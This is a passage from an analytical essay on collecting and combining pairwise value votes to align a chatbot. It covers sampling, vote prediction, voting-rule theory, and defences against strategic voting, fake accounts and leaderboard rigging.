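The developer should collect some of the votes on randomly chosen pairs, since targeted questions can't show how common cycles are across the whole graph. The developer could draw 59 random triples of values within one context and collect thirty answers on each of their pairs, about 5,300 answers in all. If none of these triples has a cycle in its true majorities, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all triples in that context do. Thirty answers will sometimes give the wrong majority, so the developer would have to collect more on the close pairs before trusting the count.

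The people who judge each pair should also be a random sample of the population. Suppose 20% of the population hold values similar to X, and 80% of this group judge X wiser than Y, while only 40% of everyone else does. Overall, 48% judge X wiser, so Y has a narrow majority. If software showed this pair only to people with values similar to X, 80% of the votes would favor X. Collecting more votes in the same way would make the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

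With random assignment, people judge some values far from their own concerns, so they may answer less carefully. A compromise is to give each participant two random pairs and one close to their own value, and to estimate the majorities from the random pairs alone. The developer should also finish the interviews and merge the cards before voting starts, so that late cards have the same chance as early ones.

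### Fewer values, or simpler questions

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of values, so shortening the list helps more than recruiting more people. The 1,500 votes in the 2023 trial would give thirty answers on each of 50 pairs. That is enough to compare every pair among ten values in one context, or among six values in each of three contexts.

Merging more cards would shorten the list. The 2023 software merged two cards only if they met the criteria described earlier, had roughly the same level of detail, and differed only in ways their holders would regard as an oversight. A looser standard would leave fewer values but could erase real disagreements. For instance, merging A and C would remove the cycle, just as a reward model does if it can't tell them apart. A developer could catch this mistake by checking how the two cards do against a third. A gets 60 votes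 against B, while C gets only 30, so people don't treat A and C as the same value.

The developer could instead drop weak values after a short first round, but this is risky when there are few votes. If a noisy first round eliminated B, C would beat both other remaining values and become the Condorcet winner, even though 70 out of 100 people judge B wiser than C.

Other systems reduce gaps by asking a simpler question. On pol.is, people vote on statements one at a time, so 85 statements need only 85 questions. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two pol.is studies for comparison, each with 300 people and 25 starting statements. Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation gave higher ratings on every relevant survey question, but those questions measured trust and satisfaction, so they don't show which system handles missing votes better. Votes on single statements can't form a cycle, but they can't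 show that one popular statement makes another unnecessary either. Wiki surveys ask people to compare pairs of ideas and let visitors add new ones, so ideas added late also have few votes.

### Predicting the missing votes

People with similar views tend to vote alike, so a model can use one person's answers to predict another's. *Preference Completion* (2015) assumes that a small number of factors, r, explains everyone's scores, and proves how many comparisons this kind of prediction needs. With 500 people and 85 values, the minimum is roughly 1.17 × r comparisons per person, so three per person might be enough for two factors but not for three. The method's guarantee requires considerably more than this minimum.

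*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) instead divides people into types that share the same scores. Even if the developer knows everyone's type, doubling the number of values at least doubles the comparisons needed from each type, so small groups will run out of voters first.

Both methods give each person or type a single set of scores, so they assume that individuals are consistent. They can still predict a majority cycle, because different people can have different scores. This makes them safer than a single Bradley-Terry fit for the whole population, which can't predict a cycle.

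A language model could predict votes from the text of the cards, even for a value that nobody has judged. But the table could then mostly measure how consistent the model is. If people judged 100 of the 3,570 pairs and the model predicted the rest, 97% of the table would come from the model. If the human-judged pairs were scattered at random, only about two of the 98,770 triples of values would consist entirely of human votes.

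To check whether the predictions remove real cycles, the developer can collect human votes on all three pairs in some triples, hide them from the model, and compare the predicted cycles with the real ones. Testing accuracy on single pairs isn't enough, because in the four-value example a model could predict five of the six majorities correctly and still miss the cycle by getting C over A wrong. Predicted votes are probably best used to decide which pairs to show people, with only human votes counting towards the winner.

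### One comparison per person, or several

A developer who only needs majority margins can ask each person about a single random pair, because a margin is the difference between the shares of people on each side. But one answer per person doesn't show which opinions go together. Suppose half the people in one town judge A wiser than B and C wiser than D, and the other half judge the reverse on both. In a second town, half judge A wiser than B and D wiser than C, and the other half judge the reverse on both. If each person answers one question, both pairs split 50 to 50 in both towns. Asking everyone both questions shows who agrees with whom, which the developer needs to know before training separate models for groups.

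Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. They describe each option by a list of features and each person by a list of weights, θ. A question is the difference q between two options' features, and the person answers "yes" if the sum of those differences, weighted by θ, is positive. If the questions are random, the average of the q's to which a person says "yes" is proportional to θ. One answer from each of many people is therefore enough to find the population's average weights, and from those the option with the highest average utility.

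The average weights don't show how much people differ. If half the population has weights θ and the other half has −θ, every question splits the population evenly, whatever θ is. When each person answers two random questions, the developer can multiply the two q's together and average the products over the people who say "yes" to both. This average shows how much the weights vary and which ones are correlated. Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given enough people. One answer per person can also be enough if people say "yes" only when their preference is strong.

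These results assume that utilities are weighted sums of the features and that the developer can ask about a difference in any direction. A fixed list of 85 cards allows only some directions, and the 2023 trial used questions chosen for closeness rather than at random. Three judgments per person could still reveal some broad camps, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Halpern and colleagues explain that when each person makes only one comparison, an even split could come from an indifferent population or from one that divides equally between strong opposing views. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes a similar point about forced choices, where disagreement can reflect lasting differences between people, answers that the two options didn't allow, or both. Offering a "neither" option and repeating questions can separate many of these cases, since people who answer at random will contradict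 themselves half the time when asked again.

Repeated questions matter more if people's answers are noisy and the developer wants to know average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that each person's answers follow a Bradley-Terry curve but doesn't restrict how utilities differ between people. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person can't reliably reveal even the average. Ge and colleagues get a more favourable result because they assume that features explain people's utilities.

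In Aiyer and Shao's model, each person answers the same question several times. The obvious method estimates each person's utility gap and caps it at the largest possible value, but the cap biases the estimates, and averaging over more people doesn't remove the bias. This method may need four times as many repeats per person to detect a difference half as large. A better method replaces the log-odds for W wins in d repeats, ln(W/(d − W)), with H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k. For five wins out of five, the log-odds are infinite but this estimate is 2.28. With this method, detecting a difference half as large takes only a fixed number of extra repeats per person, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

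Few systems collect repeats on that scale. Aiyer and Shao cite data from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Their proof also assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, which may not hold if people remember what they said before. For a moral graph, a developer could ask most participants about a few random pairs and pay a small panel to return on several days to answer the repeated questions and the complete triples.

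## Protecting the result from strategic voting

In the 2023 trial, an arrow backed by nine votes to six would have reversed if two of the nine had switched sides. The rules described so far assume honest answers, but anyone who cares which value a chatbot learns has a reason to answer dishonestly. A campaign group might want the chatbot to spread the group's moral outlook, and a company might prefer a value that suits its product.

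### Four ways to influence the result

A participant can misreport a comparison, such as by saying that C is wiser than A while believing the opposite. They can also add near-copies of a card, which can change the winner under Bradley-Terry and some other rules. Even when near-copies don't change the winner directly, they spread the votes over more pairs. Adding ten cards to a pool of 85 raises the number of pairs from 3,570 to 4,465. A group can enrol many accounts, and people who can choose which pairs to answer can put all their votes on the pairs where they most affect the result.

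Klingefjord and colleagues claimed that their method was robust only against well-meaning people with ideological views, such as someone repeating a slogan they haven't thought much about. To test this, they had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was. Those who opened ideologically were as likely as the others to say that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. This suggests that the interview is fair to such people, but it doesn't show that the method can withstand someone who sets out to change the result. The researchers also argue that a value is hard to fake because only someone who lives by it knows what to attend to. This protection is weak now that anyone can ask a language model to write the answers.

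The trial also gave many participants a stake in the comparisons they judged, because the software picked stories close to each person's own value. Someone who described a value they didn't hold could have influenced which pairs they saw.

### What the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies

A voting rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a winner they like better by misreporting their views. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that, with three or more values, a strategyproof rule either has some value that can never win or always picks one fixed person's top choice (Xia, *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, 2012).

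The four-value example shows how people can get their first choice by lying. The table could have come from 100 people, 15 of whom rank B first and A above C. If everyone is honest, A wins under Split Cycle. If six of the 15 each tell one lie, that C is wiser than A, C's majority over A grows from 55 to 61. The smallest majority in the cycle is then A's 60 over B, so Split Cycle discards it and B wins. The 30 people who rank A first can't respond, because their honest answers already give A all the support they can.

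The theorem proves that opportunities for strategic voting exist, but not that they are common or easy to spot. It applies only when people submit full rankings and the rule returns one winner without using chance. Participants in a moral graph answer a few separate questions instead, but that alone doesn't protect the result, because Gibbard proved a broader version for any kind of ballot. Unless one person decides or only two results are possible, someone's best answer can depend on how others vote.

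People may be tempted to lie because the developer uses the arrows together to choose a winner. Someone who wanted each arrow to be right would have no reason to lie, because a vote on A and C can only push the arrow between them in the direction of the vote.

### Full rankings and lotteries

Strategic voting is still a problem when the result is a full ranking instead of a single winner. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that people want the final ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. With four or more values, and for most even numbers of voters, no strategyproof rule can both treat all voters equally and respect every unanimous comparison. Kemeny's rule is strategyproof in this sense when there are at most three values. Lederer found the impossibility proof with a computer and checked it with a second program.

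Lederer also measures a liar's gain by counting the pairs of values on which the final ranking agrees with the liar's true ranking. With 85 values, lying under Kemeny's rule can multiply this count by at least 3,485 in the worst case. The best rule in the analysis limits the factor to 83. But that rule orders values by the worst rank anyone gives them, so one participant can ruin a value's position by ranking it last. This makes the rule unsuitable for hundreds of people.

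Random dictatorship partly solves this problem. The developer draws one participant at random and uses their top value. Participants always do best by answering honestly, because their answers matter only if they are drawn. In the population above, A and C would each win 30% of the time and B 40%. But a group with a tenth of the accounts would decide the result in a tenth of the draws, so the rule doesn't protect against fake accounts.

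People can still gain by lying under other lotteries. If the same six people falsely say that C is wiser than A, the maximal lottery's probabilities change from 57% to 49% for A, from 14% to 27% for B, and from 29% to 24% for C. The six gain however strongly they prefer one option to another, because B, their favourite, becomes more likely and C, their least favourite of the three, becomes less likely.

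### Margin of victory

A developer can measure how vulnerable a result is to manipulation without knowing whether anyone lied. *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (Döring and Peters, 2024) defines a winner's margin of victory as the smallest number of individual comparisons that would have to change for it to stop winning. If the number is small, errors or minor manipulation could have produced the wrong winner, so Döring and Peters suggest a recount or a fresh look at the data.

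In the four-value example, A's margin of victory under Split Cycle is 6. If six of the people who judged A wiser than B switch, A's majority over B falls from 60 to 54, which is smaller than C's majority of 55 over A, so B wins. Five switches would produce a tie between A and B. The same six switches also make B win under Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule.

Under the Borda rule, B has 200 winning judgments and A has 160. Each answer switched from B to A narrows the gap by two, so 20 switches produce a tie and 21 put A first. Bradley-Terry gives the same result because it follows the Borda order here.

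| Way of changing the winner | Split Cycle, from A to B | Bradley-Terry, from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Change existing answers on A and B | 6 | 21 |
| Add new answers on A and B | 10 | 41, or 101 if every pair has equal weight |
| Have people lie in their own interest | 6 lies, about C and A | 41 lies, about other pairs |

The last row matters for strategic voting because the people who would switch in the first row don't gain from switching. Someone who wants A to beat B already says that A is wiser than B, so under Bradley-Terry, A's supporters have to lie about other pairs, for instance by saying that D is wiser than B. Each such lie narrows the gap by only one, so they need at least 21 people, nearly all of whom have to lie twice.

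Six votes is also within the range of chance, as the earlier resampling showed, so A's win is doubtful even if every participant is honest.

### Why close cycles are the weak point

When a value beats all the others, an opponent has to reverse one of its majorities or create a false cycle. If A had beaten C by 55 to 45, B's supporters would need 16 false answers about C and A to create a cycle that makes B win. In a cycle that already exists, the winner depends on which majority is smallest, and two large majorities can be almost the same size. Suppose A beats B with 65 votes, C beats A with 64 and B beats C with 70. Each majority is well above 50, but changing two answers can make B win instead of A.

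Adding participants protects the result most when the true majorities differ in size. Xia studies how many votes must change in a large random election to achieve a goal, such as making a particular option win. For many rules, including Borda, Copeland and ranked pairs, Xia proves that this number usually grows in proportion to either the number of voters or its square root, unless the goal is already met or impossible. Suppose each pair has 10,000 judgments. If the true majorities are 60% for A over B and 55% for C over A, making B win takes about 500 changed answers. If both are 57.5%, chance determines which looks smaller in the sample, and about 56 changes would typically reverse the result.

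Groups of voters face a similar threshold. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) describes earlier proofs that a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of voters almost never changes the result, while a much larger one can almost always elect whomever it likes. That square root is about 22 for 500 voters and 100 for 10,000. The proofs assume that everyone else votes at random, so they are only a rough guide to a real study.

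### How often lying pays

Simulations of many elections suggest that Split Cycle is harder to manipulate than Borda, although the example makes it look easier. In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024), Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically. Each network received one voter's preferences and some information about the other votes, such as which candidate a majority preferred in each pair. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates.

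The networks easily learned to manipulate Borda's method, which Borda himself reportedly said was "intended for only honest men". Split Cycle and Minimax, which picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, were the least manipulable of the eight methods overall. In one set of elections, where voters preferred candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks couldn't learn to profit from lying under Split Cycle. The four-value example differs because it was built around a close cycle, while B has a large Borda lead.

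The networks' success depended on the information they received. In two of the three kinds of simulated election, large enough networks could gain by voting strategically under every method when given only the winner of each head-to-head contest. Under Split Cycle, networks given only the candidate who would win if everyone voted honestly gained little or nothing. Holliday and colleagues studied only one manipulator at a time and left organised groups to later work.

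### Strategic feedback in AI training

People who compare a chatbot's answers have similar incentives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes them as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their comparisons, and recommends rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that under one existing training method, a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. This can happen when the labeler disagrees with all the others and claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, including the labeler.

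Preventing such behaviour completely also limits how much welfare a method can guarantee. They prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare, which is 0.2% for 500 labelers. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to show that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeler or choose between two fixed outcomes. In the worst case, that labeler wants the opposite of what everyone else wants, or neither outcome gives anyone much welfare.

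Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more hopeful result by assuming that the developer already has each person's reported preferences and only needs to combine them, and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. People can then vote separately on each decision the model will face, and nobody gains by lying. Random dictatorship is also strategyproof in this setting, and the developer can usually replace the random draw with a single model whose varied answers give everyone the same expected utility.

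The loss from random dictatorship can still be unlimited in theory. Suppose 90 people slightly prefer a warm reply and gain 1 point each from it, while ten people need a frank one and gain 50 each. The frank reply is worth 500 points in total and the warm one 90, but a random draw picks the warm reply nine times in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, which makes the worst-case proofs less alarming. But a moral graph can't copy the separate votes, because asking people which reply they want in each conversation would mean no longer trying to learn which value is wiser.

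### Manipulation of public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes, is the closest large-scale test. In simulations for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), an attacker needed a few thousand votes to move a model up or down the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that hundreds can be enough. Its experiments, which used about 1.7 million past votes, showed that votes on other models can also move the target model because all the scores are linked. The researchers tested several defences but concluded that the problem needs more work. These results show that manipulation is possible, but in January 2025 the site's operators knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking.

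Rankings can be fragile even without an attacker. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes whose removal would most change a Bradley-Terry ranking. Removing two of 57,477 votes from a Chatbot Arena dataset changed which model ranked first. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert judges and carefully written prompts, were much less sensitive to removed votes.

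One method estimates each vote's influence, removes the most influential votes and fits the scores again. Any change it finds is real, but it can miss others. It takes less than three minutes on about 50,000 votes, so a developer could easily run it before publishing Bradley-Terry scores.

### Fake accounts under PageRank

PageRank has an additional weakness because even a card that has beaten nothing gets a baseline score from random jumps, which it can pass on to cards judged wiser. With the usual damping factor of 0.85, ten fake accounts can raise card X from 1 to 9.5 times the baseline if each creates a weak card and judges X wiser than that card.

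In the four-value graph without the narrow arrow from A to C, A comes first with a score of 3.3 times the baseline. If someone invented three cards and placed them below X, X would score 3.55 times the baseline and overtake A, even though nobody had compared X with A, B, C or D. Merging duplicates wouldn't prevent this if the three cards described different weak values.

One way to prevent this is to let random jumps land only on cards from verified participants. An invented card with no incoming arrows then has a score of zero and can't raise the score of any other card. But the developer must decide whom to trust, and sincere cards from unverified people also receive no random jumps.

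Fake accounts could instead judge X wiser than A. That single arrow would give X 3.8 times the baseline and first place. X would also win under Split Cycle, because it would have beaten A and lost to nothing. Changing the rule doesn't solve this problem, but requiring more votes per arrow forces attackers to use more accounts. If an arrow needs at least 15 votes, a group needs at least eight accounts to control it. A high minimum would also remove many arrows based on honest votes from a graph as sparse as the one from 2023.

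### Defences and what they cost

Assigning pairs at random is probably the best first step. A group's share of the votes on each pair then roughly matches its share of all participants. To cast six of the 100 votes on C and A, B's supporters would need about 6% of all participants to join the plan. If they could choose their pairs, six people would be enough. However, people may answer less carefully when they are assigned unfamiliar values. The developer also has to stop people from restarting repeatedly to get the pair they want.

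Random assignment does little against someone with thousands of accounts, so the developer also needs to verify identities. Verification excludes people without suitable documents, and others may not want to discuss abortion or their faith under their real name. A separate organisation could check identities and issue one-time codes, so that the developer never learns who said what. Verification still doesn't prevent real people from coordinating their answers.

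Once each person has only one account, the developer can cap the number of votes per person. The 2023 trial in effect did this, since each person could cast at most three of a possible 1,500 votes, or 0.2%. But if an arrow has only 15 votes, one vote is nearly 7% of them, so the developer also needs enough votes on each pair. A cap also stops honest volunteers from answering more questions, which makes it harder to fill the gaps in the table.

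Preventing people from judging their own cards can make strategic voting more effective. Suppose nobody in the four-value example may judge the value they rank first. Only the 40 people who rank B first could then compare C with A, so B's supporters would control the pair on which they gain by lying. If the 15 of them who favour A over C all lied, every majority in the cycle would be unanimous and A, B and C would tie. The rule also excludes the people who know a value best from experience. Random assignment limits their influence but still allows them to judge that value.

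Using a median can limit the effect of exaggeration. If five people want a chatbot's warmth set at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, the average is 3.8 and the median is 3. If the last person asks for 90, the average rises to 20 but the median stays at 3. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea by estimating how much each labeler cares about each feature, taking the median for each feature, and then choosing cautiously within the range of uncertainty.

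Their method is only approximately strategyproof. The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes, so halving the gain takes four times as many comparisons. Three per person would be far too few. The method also assumes that the chatbot can adjust every feature independently, and it can't be applied directly to A, B and C because values in a cycle have no middle. It is better suited to questions such as how warm or frank the chatbot should be than to a choice between cards.

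Developers could also pay people in ways that reward honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions schemes that do this even when nobody can check the answers. The payments would have to outweigh what people hope to gain by changing the chatbot, and that may be impossible when those people belong to a committed campaign group.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) considers contracts and test questions infeasible with anonymous users, and filters and weights their answers instead. In a moral graph, such a filter could wrongly flag a sincere minority as manipulators, so the developer should show that it doesn't remove unusual views more often than common ones.

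The developer should publish the majority margins and the margin of victory, but only after voting closes. Interim results would show a group where to concentrate its votes, and in the simulations, knowing which option wins each pair was often enough to benefit from lying. Withholding results means participants can't check the count as it happens, so an independent auditor should have access to it.

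The developer should also decide in advance what to do if the margin is small. If the number of doubtful accounts exceeds the margin of victory, it makes sense to have a new random sample of verified people vote on the deciding pairs, which in the example are A with B and C with A. If the new votes are still too close, the developer can report that A and B are tied.
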